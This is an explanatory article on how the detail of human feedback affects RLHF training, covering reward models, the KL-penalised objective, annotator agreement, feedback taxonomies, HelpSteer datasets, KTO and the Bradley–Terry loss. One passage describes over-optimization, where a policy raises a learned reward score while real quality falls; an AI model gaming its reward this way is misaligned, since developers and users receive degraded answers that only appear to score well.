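# The Granularity of Human Feedback in Iterative Model Training

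## How a model is trained on human judgments of its answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgments of an AI model's outputs to improve the model. Annotators, the people a developer pays to judge, correct or write outputs for training, say which of the model's answers are better. The developer then adjusts the model to make answers like the preferred ones more likely, and usually repeats the process with the adjusted model. RLHF became widely known in 2022, when OpenAI said it had used the method to train ChatGPT. The granularity of the feedback is its level of detail, which can range from a thumbs-up on a whole answer to a paragraph explaining what is wrong with the third sentence.

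A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. It repeats this with the longer text until it draws a token that marks the end. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a chain of decisions in which the text so far is the situation, the next token is the action, and the model is the policy, the rule that gives each possible action its probability. The policy also gives every complete answer a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Because the draws are random, one prompt can yield many different answers, which people can compare.

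In its first stage of training, on huge amounts of web text, a model learns to continue text rather than answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with only the first stage of training, continued with George W. Bush and then moved on to the governor of Florida, a gambling law and facts about the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built by training the Llama model further, named Bush, gave the dates of both terms and stopped.

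Imitation closes part of that gap. Developers show the model example answers and train it to reproduce them, a step called supervised fine-tuning or instruction tuning. But someone has to write the good answers, and imitation doesn't teach the model which answers to avoid. Further improvement requires a measure of quality that training can increase. For a sum, a program can provide that measure by checking the result. Chaudhari and colleagues give humour as an example where this isn't possible, because a person can tell whether a reply is funny but cannot write down criteria that would let a computer score it. The same is true of tact, clarity and much of what people mean by a helpful answer.

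Human judgments take the place of the missing formula. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, Lambert says they succeed largely because it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The judgments are usually relative, so an annotator may prefer one answer to another even when both are wrong.

### One round, from prompt to updated model

The developer might, for example, have the model answer the prompt "Why do leaves change colour in autumn?" twice. Answer A is warm and easy to follow, but it states that trees make their yellow pigment in autumn. The pigment is in the leaf all summer, but green chlorophyll hides it. Answer B gets this right, but its prose is stiffer.

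An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. This judgment is called a comparison, and the developer stores it as three pieces of text: the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one.

The next stage of training uses far more answers than people could read, so the developer trains a second model to score them instead. This reward model is usually a copy of the instruction-tuned model, altered to take a prompt and an answer and return a single number. The developer adjusts it on many comparisons until it tends to score preferred answers higher than rejected ones. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method became standard, the comparisons covered 33,000 prompts. Suppose the finished reward model gives A a score of 0.4 and B 1.3.

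Chaudhari and colleagues point out that this method depends on two assumptions: that a score can represent what people want, and that a neural network can approximate that score. The second is less reliable in practice because the comparisons cover only a tiny part of all possible prompts and answers. When text is unlike anything the annotators saw, the reward model may give it a score that has little relation to what they would have thought of it.

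Next, the policy generates new answers to the leaf question and to many other prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), and the reward model scores each one without any person reading it. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters so that the tokens of high-scoring answers become more likely and those of low-scoring answers less likely.

When asked about leaves again, the updated policy will mostly give answers like B. Some may be both accurate and warm. Others may have new faults that no annotator has seen yet, so annotators compare a new batch of pairs. Sampling, judging and updating make up one round. Older comparisons become less useful with each round because they concern answers the policy no longer gives.

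### The objective and its penalty for drift

In mathematical form, the update looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

- $x$ is a prompt from the developer's collection $D$, and $y$ is an answer to it.
- $\pi$ is the policy in training, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$.
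- $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for that answer. $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, here over prompts and over the answers that the policy itself draws.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of an earlier version, most often the one that came out of instruction tuning.
- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has drifted from the reference model. It is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the policy's own answers, and it is zero when the two models behave identically.
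- $\beta$ is a number that the developer chooses to set the price of drift.

The first term alone would reward any text that scores well, including text that scores well by accident. The penalty makes it expensive for the policy to favour answers that the reference model would hardly ever have given. How expensive depends on $\beta$, and the exact solution of the problem, which Lambert derives, makes the effect visible:

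$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Here $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy is thus the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. If the reference model was equally likely to give A and B, their scores of 0.4 and 1.3 make B about 2.5 times as likely as A when $\beta$ is 1. When $\beta$ is 0.1, B becomes about 8,000 times as likely, and A almost disappears because of a gap that a slightly different set of annotators might have reversed. An answer that the reference model almost never gives needs an enormous score to become common, so judgments mostly redistribute probability among answers the model was already reasonably likely to give.

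Developers use the penalty despite its drawbacks because the reward model only approximates what people want. Training too hard against it can raise the reward score while real quality falls, which is called over-optimization. According to Lambert, the cruder symptoms include repeated text, sudden changes of language, and mathematical reasoning that reads well but ends in a badly wrong answer. Lambert considers some over-optimization unavoidable whenever the reward comes from a learned model, so the penalty limits the damage but doesn't remove the cause. The penalty was still the most popular safeguard of its kind in 2026.

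Some methods do not use a separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization, optimizes the same objective but trains the policy directly on the comparisons.

### What a comparison leaves out

The annotator chose B because the other answer made a false statement about the yellow pigment, but the stored comparison doesn't include that reason. From this pair alone, a reward model could just as easily learn to prefer stiff prose to warm prose. It can learn to separate accuracy from tone only by training on many pairs, including some in which the warmer answer is also the more accurate one.

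The standard update is just as coarse, because it assigns one reward to the whole answer and treats all the tokens as a single action. The good sentences in answer A therefore get the same low score as the faulty one.

The annotator could have marked the false sentence to show where the error was, rewritten it to correct the error as well, or explained the error by commenting that the pigment is there all summer. Any of these takes longer than a click and requires an annotator who knows why the sentence is false, not just that B seems better. The developer also needs a training method that can use the extra information, because the reward model described above can't. For the same money, then, a developer can buy many coarse judgments or fewer detailed ones. The choice depends on what is gained and lost when each judgment carries more detail.

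### Agreement between judges

Training on human judgments depends partly on how reliable those judgments are. The usual evidence of reliability is agreement, meaning how often different judges give the same judgment on the same material. A raw percentage can overstate reliability, since two people who chose between pairs of answers by tossing coins would agree half the time.

Kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed share of matching judgments and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

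Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two judges, and Fleiss's kappa measures it among more. *MentalMARBERT* (2026), a study of Arabic texts on mental health, follows a convention that counts values from 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial agreement. Judges comparing long or subjective answers often agree less than that. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.428 because chance agreement was about half. Kappa was higher for law and regulation (0.503) than for the arts (0.348). In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in conversation, pairs of judges comparing the same conversations agreed between 49% and 63% of the time, with kappas from -0.02 to 0.23. The exact values mean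 little because there were only three judges, but one person's preference on such material clearly predicts another's poorly.

People are not fully consistent with themselves either. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), annotators given duplicate questions repeated their earlier judgment 82% of the time on average.

Kappa can be near zero even when annotators agree on almost every judgment. In one check for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how models use what they remember about a user's preferences, two annotators agreed on 97.75% of their judgments but had a kappa of -0.010. Nearly every judgment fell into one category, so chance alone would have produced 97.77% agreement. The annotators clearly agreed about the ordinary cases, but kappa provides no evidence that they agreed about the exceptions, which are often what a developer most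 wants to find.

A model can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other, so low agreement limits what it can learn less than it may seem. The study of research reports treats its 71.4% agreement rate as a practical upper bound for any model that learns from those labels. But suppose that on every pair, 83% of experts would favour one report and 17% the other. Two experts picked at random would agree about 72% of the time, while a model that always predicted the majority view would match a single expert 83% of the time. Many noisy judgments can add up to a fairly clear signal if the noise differs from judge to judge, but a bias that all the judges share does not average out.

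### Human judgments among other signals

The feedback used in training now comes partly from people and partly from AI models, which compare or grade answers in place of human annotators. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI judgments are consistent but have systematic biases that can pass into the trained model.

Automatic checks provide a third signal when a program can verify the result. For example, a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, or whether every sentence of a poem about a goldfish starts with the letter g, as one prompt in Lambert's chapter requires. Developers often combine these signals in a single training run. The last training stage for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used automatic checks for reasoning problems and reward models for general preferences.

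Developers of leading models do not publish the proportions of human and AI feedback they use. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists reinforcement learning from both human and AI feedback but does not give the share of each. Its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 still lists "preference selection" among the tasks of outside workers, again without amounts. Google (2026), in a summary of Gemini's training data, mentions human-preference data alongside instruction and reinforcement learning data. Open models only partly fill this gap, since according to Lambert, none as of 2026 had been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

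## How kinds of feedback are classified and how much each can convey

Feedback can be detailed because it judges a small unit or because it gives a lot of information about the unit it judges. An annotator who puts a cross beside one false sentence judges a small unit but gives little information about it, while one who writes a paragraph about the whole answer judges a larger unit in more depth. The unit can be a whole conversation, an answer, a step of reasoning or action, a passage or a single word. The form of the judgment varies independently of the unit. A label puts the unit in a category such as good or bad, a rating scores it on a scale, a comparison chooses between two alternatives, and a ranking orders three or more. A critique explains in writing what is wrong or right, and an edit changes the text itself.

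Almost any unit can be combined with any form. In the table, most examples for answers and passages use the two answers about autumn leaves. The examples for words use a translation from *Bridging the Gap* (Fernandes et al., 2023). The translation turned a Portuguese sentence meaning "The best food in the world is Portuguese" into "The worst food in the world are Portuguese".

| Unit | Label | Rating | Comparison or ranking | Critique | Edit |
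|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Problem solved: yes | 4 out of 5 for the whole exchange | The first of two conversations was more patient | "It kept repeating an explanation I hadn't followed" | (rare) |
| Answer | Thumbs-up for A | 2 out of 5 for A's accuracy | B is better than A | "Friendly, but wrong about the pigment" | A, rewritten without the error |
| Step | Line 3 of a calculation: wrong | 1 out of 5 for line 3 | One way of continuing from line 2 beats another | "This divides by a number that could be zero" | Line 3, corrected |
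| Passage | Sentence on yellow pigment: false | The same sentence: serious error | One wording of the sentence is clearer than another | "The pigment is there all summer" | The sentence, corrected |
| Word | "worst": mistranslated | "worst": major error; "are": minor error | "best" is better than "nicest" | "'Are' doesn't agree with 'food'" | "worst" changed to "best" |

Annotators rarely edit whole conversations because if they change the model's first reply, the user's next message may no longer make sense. Most large-scale training relies mainly on comparisons of whole answers, according to *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback*, a survey from August 2026.

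### Three taxonomies

Fernandes and colleagues classify feedback on generated text by its format, its purpose, whether developers use it during training or generation, and whether they use it directly or through a model that imitates the judges. The formats are scores, rankings, natural language, and a remaining group that includes edits, scores on several qualities, and a scheme in which professional translators mark each error with its type and severity. That last scheme differs from a single score in the unit of text judged as well as in form, but the taxonomy doesn't classify feedback separately by unit.

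*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) does separate them. It derives nine dimensions of feedback from 141 papers on people teaching robots, game-playing agents and language models. The right-hand column applies these dimensions to a thumbs-up that a chatbot user gives without being asked.

| Dimension | Possible values | The thumbs-up |
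|---|---|---|
| Intent | Evaluate, instruct, describe, none | Evaluate |
| Expression | Explicit, implicit | Explicit |
| Engagement | Proactive, reactive | Proactive |
| Target relation | Absolute, relative | Absolute |
| Content level | Instance, feature, meta-level | Instance |
| Target actuality | Observed, hypothetical | Observed |
| Temporal granularity | Single step, segment, episode, entire behaviour | Episode (the whole answer) |
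| Choice set size | Binary, discrete, infinite | Binary |
| Exclusivity | Only signal, one of several | Depends on the training |

Temporal granularity is the unit being judged. Choice set size, which Metz and colleagues also call value granularity, is how finely the judge can grade that unit. The engagement dimension matters because a user who can click at any time but rarely does is probably reacting to something very good or very bad, so a developer should read that click differently from one that a paid annotator had to make. Natural language counts as implicit, alongside gestures and facial expressions, because a model has to interpret it before it can serve as a reward. This classification is odd, since a carefully written critique is among the most deliberate kinds of feedback.

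*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* first classifies feedback by form. Ordinal feedback ranks outputs, cardinal feedback gives each output its own label or score, and linguistic feedback uses words. Linguistic feedback includes edits and example answers, which prescribe a better text, and comments, which only describe what should change. Granularity is a separate dimension with two levels, the outcome and the process that led to it. The other dimensions are the source of the feedback and whether it concerns one turn or a longer interaction.

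The schemes classify even ordinary kinds of feedback differently. Metz and colleagues treat a thumbs-up and a comparison as binary feedback and separate them only by whether the judgment is relative, whereas the 2026 survey puts them in different main classes. Fernandes and colleagues list an edit as a miscellaneous format, the nine-dimension scheme treats it as a kind of instruction, and the 2026 survey groups it near critiques. A claim that "language feedback" works better than ratings may therefore refer to comments, rewritten answers or both, and the two need different training methods.

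### Feedback as a choice among options

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a common mathematical form instead of a list of types. They wrote about robots, but the idea carries over to text. Whatever a person does in response to a model's output, they could have done something else, and they probably chose the option that best fits what they want. The probability of choosing option $c^*$ is

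$$P(c^{*} \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\big(\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \psi(c^{*})}[r(y)]\big)}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \psi(c)}[r(y)]\big)}$$

- $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of options the person had.
- $r(y)$ is the value the person puts on output $y$, which the developer wants to learn.
- $\psi$, the grounding function, translates an option into the outputs it stands for. In a comparison each option is simply an answer. An instruction such as "be more formal" stands for all the answers that would satisfy it, each equally likely.
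- $\lambda$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero the choice is random, and as $\lambda$ grows the best option almost always wins.

If the person values the two leaf answers at 0.4 and 1.3, they choose the better one 71% of the time with $\lambda = 1$ and about 99% of the time with $\lambda = 5$. The developer uses the same formula to infer $r$ from a choice, giving more credence to values of $r$ that would have made the observed choice likely and less to the others. With two options, this is the formula developers normally use to train reward models on comparisons.

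How much a piece of feedback conveys depends heavily on which options the annotator is assumed to have chosen from. An edit can be read as a choice between the original text and the corrected one, which shows only that the correction is better. It can also be read as a choice among all the corrections the annotator might have made, which shows that this one is about as good as any of them. The second reading extracts far more from the same edit, but it is wrong if the annotator fixed one error and ignored the rest. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that when nobody observes the options, the developer may get them wrong and infer the wrong reward.

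The options also change what simple signals mean. People tend to reward and punish a robot according to how it performs relative to their expectations, so Jeon and colleagues treat a punishment as a choice of the behaviour the person expected over the behaviour they saw. On that reading, a thumbs-down on a good answer makes sense if the model is usually excellent. Similarly, a robot that hears "Do not go into the water" could comply by standing still, but a person who wanted that would have told it to stand still.

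Because every type of feedback now has the same form, a developer can learn from different judgments together by multiplying their probabilities. The developer can also calculate which type is expected to reveal the most next, given the cost of collecting it. In Jeon and colleagues' test environments, demonstrations of good behaviour were the best choice early on, when little was known about the reward, and comparisons were best later. Language-model training also usually starts with demonstrations and moves on to comparisons.

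### The most a judgment can convey

The number of options limits how much information one judgment can convey. A choice among $N$ options conveys at most $\log_2 N$ bits, where one bit is enough to answer a question with two equally likely answers.

| Judgment | Options | Ceiling in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | 2 | 1 |
| Comparison of two answers | 2 | 1 |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 5 | 2.3 |
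| Full ranking of four answers | 24 | 4.6 |
| True or false for each of ten sentences | 1,024 | 10 |
| Full ranking of nine answers | 362,880 | 18.5 |

A ranking conveys less information than its number of comparisons suggests. Nine answers form 36 pairs, but if A beats B and B beats C, the order of A and C can usually be inferred, so the 36 comparisons together convey at most 18.5 bits. The maximum for free text is so high that it is almost meaningless. A twenty-word comment drawn from a thousand-word vocabulary could in principle convey about 200 bits, but most of the possible word sequences are nonsense, and much of the rest has nothing to do with the quality of the answer.

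Feedback conveys the maximum number of bits only if judges use all the options equally often. If 90% of clicks are thumbs-up, a click conveys 0.47 bits on average. An annotator who gives only threes and fours on a five-point scale conveys at most one bit per rating.

Errors reduce the amount further. If an annotator picks the wrong one of two answers with probability $p$, and either answer is equally likely to be the better one, the choice conveys

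$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits about which is better. One mistake in ten cuts a comparison to 0.53 bits, and three in ten cut it to 0.12. If experts divide 83 to 17 over every pair of research reports, one expert's vote conveys about a third of a bit about the majority view. Finer scales don't escape this problem, because judges who can reliably tell good from bad may still disagree about whether an answer deserves a three or a four.

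Some information then disappears before training begins. In HelpSteer3, a public dataset from NVIDIA, each comparison has a score for how strongly one answer is preferred and a written reason. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3*, which prepares these comparisons for direct preference optimization, checks only whether the overall score is above, below or equal to zero. It keeps which answer was preferred but drops the strength of the preference and the written reason. When the score is zero, it enters the same answer as both preferred and rejected, so the model learns nothing from that pair.

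### What the HelpSteer3 votes and comments contain

HelpSteer3 also allows a direct comparison of forms of feedback, because the same people judged the same material in several ways. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 pairs of answers from 17 models, collected with the help of more than 6,400 annotators. Three to five people judged each pair on a six-point scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and gave a reason in one or two sentences.

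*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* estimates how much each form of feedback reveals about the majority preference for a pair. The analysis starts with the direction of one annotator's vote, then adds the strength of that vote, and finally adds the written reason, which a small language model converts into 384 numbers. At each stage, a simple statistical classifier predicts the majority preference on pairs held back from its training, and the drop in its uncertainty, in bits, is the estimate of the information added. The direction of the vote supplied most of the information, while strength and text added only a modest amount.

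The design favours that result because the majority is made up of the annotators' own votes, so each vote helps to determine what it is supposed to predict. If three annotators voted by tossing coins, any one of them would still match the majority three times out of four. By the formula above, that vote would seem to convey 0.19 bits, even though it involved no judgment of quality.

The data cleaning makes the problem worse. Wang and colleagues kept only the three votes that agreed most, and dropped the pair if those three still differed by more than two points. Individual votes run from -3 to 3 with no zero, so the three remaining votes can favor different answers only if all of them say "slightly better". The cleaned data has a weighted kappa of 0.890, far above the 0.428 for the experts who judged research reports, and Wang and colleagues attribute part of that agreement to the cleaning.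 Knowing which answer one annotator preferred therefore leaves very little uncertainty about the majority for any text to reduce. A fairer test would predict the vote of an annotator whose judgment was not among the inputs, and would include the pairs and votes that the cleaning removed.

Written feedback was much better at predicting how strong a preference was. Given the direction of the vote, the written reason conveyed an estimated 0.892 bits about the preference's strength, compared with -0.004 after shuffling the reasons among annotators. Strength has three levels, so the maximum is about 1.6 bits. The estimate ranged from 0.716 bits for programming tasks to 0.861 for general ones.

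This result also comes partly from how the reasons are worded. In the examples on the dataset's page, NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3*, all six reasons open by restating the score as a phrase such as "slightly better" or "much better". A classifier can predict the strength from that phrase without using anything the annotator says about the answers. Shuffling the reasons shows that the result isn't due to chance, but it can't rule out this shortcut.

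The 2026 survey's introduction also says written feedback explains why annotators disagree. But the test of disagreement used only the text of the two answers, which explained 10.4% of the variation overall and 0.6% on general tasks. The survey's other conclusion, that the value of a form of feedback depends on the purpose, is more defensible. A vote may be enough to show which answer people prefer, but it can't show where a chain of reasoning went wrong. The analysis didn't involve training a language model on any of these signals, so it doesn't show how much a model would gain from each.

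### Whether one type wins across tasks

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, did train agents on different types of feedback. They used ten simulated control tasks: six in which a body learns to run, hop or swim, three driving tasks and one in which a robot arm sweeps an object into place. Software played the part of the judges. It knew the true reward for each task, and it could call on agents that had already learned to perform well. From these it produced six types of feedback:

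- ratings from 1 to 10 of short clips of behaviour;
- comparisons of two clips;
- demonstrations by an expert agent;
- corrections, in which an expert agent did better from the same starting point as a clip;
- descriptions, which gave a score to a group of similar situations and actions;
- comparisons of two such descriptions.

The researchers made five datasets per task, each containing 10,000 clips of up to 50 steps, or 10,000 groups for the descriptions. They trained a separate reward model on each type of feedback, then trained new agents to maximize that model's score and measured the true reward the agents earned.

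Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions were generally the most effective types of feedback, but demonstrations worked best on the swimming task. On three tasks, some types produced agents that matched the experts. On others, including the swimming task and one with a four-legged walker, agents did much worse than those trained on the true reward. Other types matched or beat comparisons, the usual choice for language models, across the tasks.

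The ranking also changed with the conditions. When the researchers added random errors to the feedback, descriptions were the most robust, while reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy. With less feedback, comparisons did relatively well and ratings did noticeably worse, although a ten-point rating can convey up to 3.3 bits and a comparison at most one. The researchers caution that their way of shrinking the datasets may have disadvantaged ratings and descriptions. Averaging the reward models from all six types matched the best single type on one running task but did no better than the average type on a walking task.

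A more accurate reward model did not reliably produce a better agent either. On the humanoid task, some agents came close to expert performance after training on scores that had little correlation with the true reward. Measuring how much information a reward model has captured is therefore a poor substitute for training an agent with it and checking the result.

These experiments are good evidence that no single type of feedback is best for every task, but weaker evidence in favor of descriptions. The software calculated each description from the exact average reward of many similar moments, which no human judge could do, and the researchers acknowledge that collecting such feedback from people would be difficult. Comparisons also had an advantage, because the software left out nearly equal pairs, where people make most of their mistakes. The tasks involved no language models. The experiments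 also gave each type the same number of judgments, so a 50-step expert demonstration counted the same as one choice between two clips, although a person would need far longer to produce the demonstration.

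## Labels, ratings and rankings of whole answers

To train a model on labels, ratings, comparisons or rankings of whole answers, a developer needs a loss, which is a number that measures how badly the model fits the feedback. Training makes this number as small as possible. Every loss builds in assumptions about the annotators, such as that they all mean the same thing by 3 out of 5.

### Good and bad labels

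A label on a single answer, such as a product user's thumbs-up, doesn't compare that answer with another. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which trains the policy directly on such labels, without a reward model. The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In their prospect theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and losses affect them more than gains of the same size.

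KTO first measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began:

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

This implied reward is zero when the policy $\pi_\theta$ and the reference model give the answer the same probability, and positive when the policy gives it more. KTO then assigns each labelled answer a value,

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if the label is good} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if the label is bad} \end{cases}$$

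and the loss is the average of $\lambda_y - v(x,y)$, where $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ for a good answer and $\lambda_U$ for a bad one.

- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at $z = 0$.
- $z_0$ is the reference point, the policy's overall drift from the reference model.
- $\beta$ sets how quickly the curve flattens out.
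- $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are the weights of good and bad answers.

A good answer gains value only if its probability rises by more than the policy's general drift from the reference model. If training pushes the policy away from the reference model indiscriminately, $z_0$ rises too and the loss barely improves, so only changes specific to the good answers lower the loss much. In one experiment, removing the reference point $z_0$ lowered scores on two reasoning benchmarks by 3.6 and 4.0 points. Calculating $z_0$ exactly would require new answers from the policy at every step, which is slow. KTO instead pairs each prompt in a batch with an answer to a different prompt and averages the implied rewards, which gives a biased but fast estimate.

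The weights matter when one label is much rarer than the other. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the good answers between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. If there are ten bad answers for every good one, each good answer gets a weight of 10 to 15 and each bad one gets a weight of 1. They suggest giving the bad answers more total weight for tasks such as preventing toxic language, where avoiding bad answers matters more.

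To compare KTO with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs pairs, the researchers split each pair into one good and one bad answer. KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. The largest gain was on grade-school mathematics problems, where a model trained with KTO solved 53.5% and one trained with DPO solved 40.0%. A model trained with KTO on only one answer from each pair still solved 50.0%. On a test of general knowledge, the two methods were less than half a point apart. In another experiment, KTO still outperformed DPO when the researchers discarded up to 90% of the good answers.

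These results show that training doesn't need pairs, but they are weaker evidence about labels that people give to single answers. The researchers took their labels from preference data and counted the preferred answer as good even if both were poor, an assumption they call naive. Someone who sees only one answer has to decide how good it must be to count as "good", and different people will set different thresholds.

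KTO also handles noise differently from methods based on comparisons. Because the curve flattens at both ends, answers far from the reference point have little effect on training. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer whose implied reward is 50 above or below $z_0$ has about one-fortieth of the influence of an answer at $z_0$. If a supposedly good answer has become far less likely during training, its label may be wrong, in which case ignoring it does no harm. But the label may also be right and the answer hard to learn, and then KTO can fail to teach the model something it needs. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore recommend KTO for labels and noisy comparisons, and DPO for clean, consistent comparisons.

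### Ratings of several qualities

A rating can give more information than a label, and rating several qualities separately can show what is wrong with an answer. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes an NVIDIA dataset of 21,362 answers, two for each of 10,681 prompts. About 1,000 annotators in the United States scored the answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and at least three people judged each answer.

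A reward model trained on this data returns five numbers instead of one. Its loss is the squared error

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k=1}^{5}\big(r_k(x,y) - s_k\big)^2$$

where $s_k$ is the annotators' average score for quality $k$ and $r_k(x,y)$ is the model's prediction of it. This is ordinary regression. The friendly but inaccurate answer about autumn leaves might score 2 for helpfulness, 1 for correctness and 4 for coherence, which tells the model that the facts were at fault and the prose was not.

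Reinforcement learning still needs a single reward, so the developer has to decide how much each quality counts. Wang and colleagues used

$$0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}$$

which gives the friendly answer 3.9. A stiffer, accurate answer with scores of 3, 4 and 3 would get 6.5. The weights do not come from the annotators. The researchers chose them because they best separated better from worse answers on RewardBench, a test in which a reward model has to pick the better answer in each of 2,985 pairs. Verbosity has no weight in this formula, but the researchers argue that predicting it separately helps the model tell a long answer from a good one.

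HelpSteer2 rates each answer on five attributes, but some of these ratings overlap. The correlation between helpfulness and correctness was 0.943, so the correctness score added little information beyond the helpfulness score. Verbosity had almost no correlation with helpfulness (0.06).

People also use scales differently. A strict annotator may give a 2 where a lenient one gives a 3, and the squared error treats the gap as a real difference between answers. The first HelpSteer2 ratings had a weighted kappa, a version of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily, of 0.465 for helpfulness and only 0.169 for coherence. The team then clarified the guidelines, removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others, and added two more annotators whenever helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. Annotators rated the two answers to a prompt consecutively, so that each answer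 helped calibrate the other's score. The final kappa was 0.791 for helpfulness and 0.428 for coherence. Some of the improvement comes from selection, because the team discarded about half of all the annotations and kept the ratings that agreed most.

The careful annotation of HelpSteer2 was probably worth the cost. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 88.8% on RewardBench when trained on HelpSteer2 and 66.1% when trained on the original HelpSteer, which used the same five scales but only one annotator per answer. Better annotation isn't the only possible explanation, because the original dataset's answers also came from a single, weaker model.

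### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry loss

A strict annotator and a lenient one can still agree on which of two answers is better, so comparisons avoid much of the trouble with scales. To turn them into scores, developers usually use a model that the statisticians R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score $r$, and that people choose answers in proportion to $e^{r}$. The probability that they prefer answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ is then

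$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w} + e^{r_l}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)}} = \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by $e^{r_w}$ gives the second. This is the general choice formula for two options, with the reliability $\lambda$ set to 1.

The reward model should give scores that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is the product of the separate probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the quantity to maximize into a loss to minimize:

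$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}} = -\sum_{i}\log\sigma\big(r(x_i, y_w^i) - r(x_i, y_l^i)\big)$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, describes learning from pairwise preferences as logistic regression on reward differences. If two answers' rewards differ by 1, the model predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time.

| Score of preferred answer minus score of rejected answer | Predicted preference | Loss | Pull on the scores |
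|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The last column is $1 - \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, which is how strongly the pair pushes the two scores apart. Pairs that the model already ranks confidently and correctly have almost no effect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this as a built-in focus on hard examples. But the push is strongest when the model's order contradicts the annotator's, so an obvious pair that an annotator carelessly mislabels also gets a lot of weight. KTO instead gives less weight to the labels that fit the model's scores worst.

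The loss depends only on the gap between scores for the same prompt, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt does not change it. Scores for different prompts are therefore not comparable, and an answer that scores 4 on one prompt may be worse than an answer that scores 2 on another. A developer who wants to keep only answers above a fixed standard is better off with regression, whose scores keep the meaning of the original scale. For InstructGPT, OpenAI partly addressed the problem by shifting all the scores so that the annotators' own example answers averaged zero.

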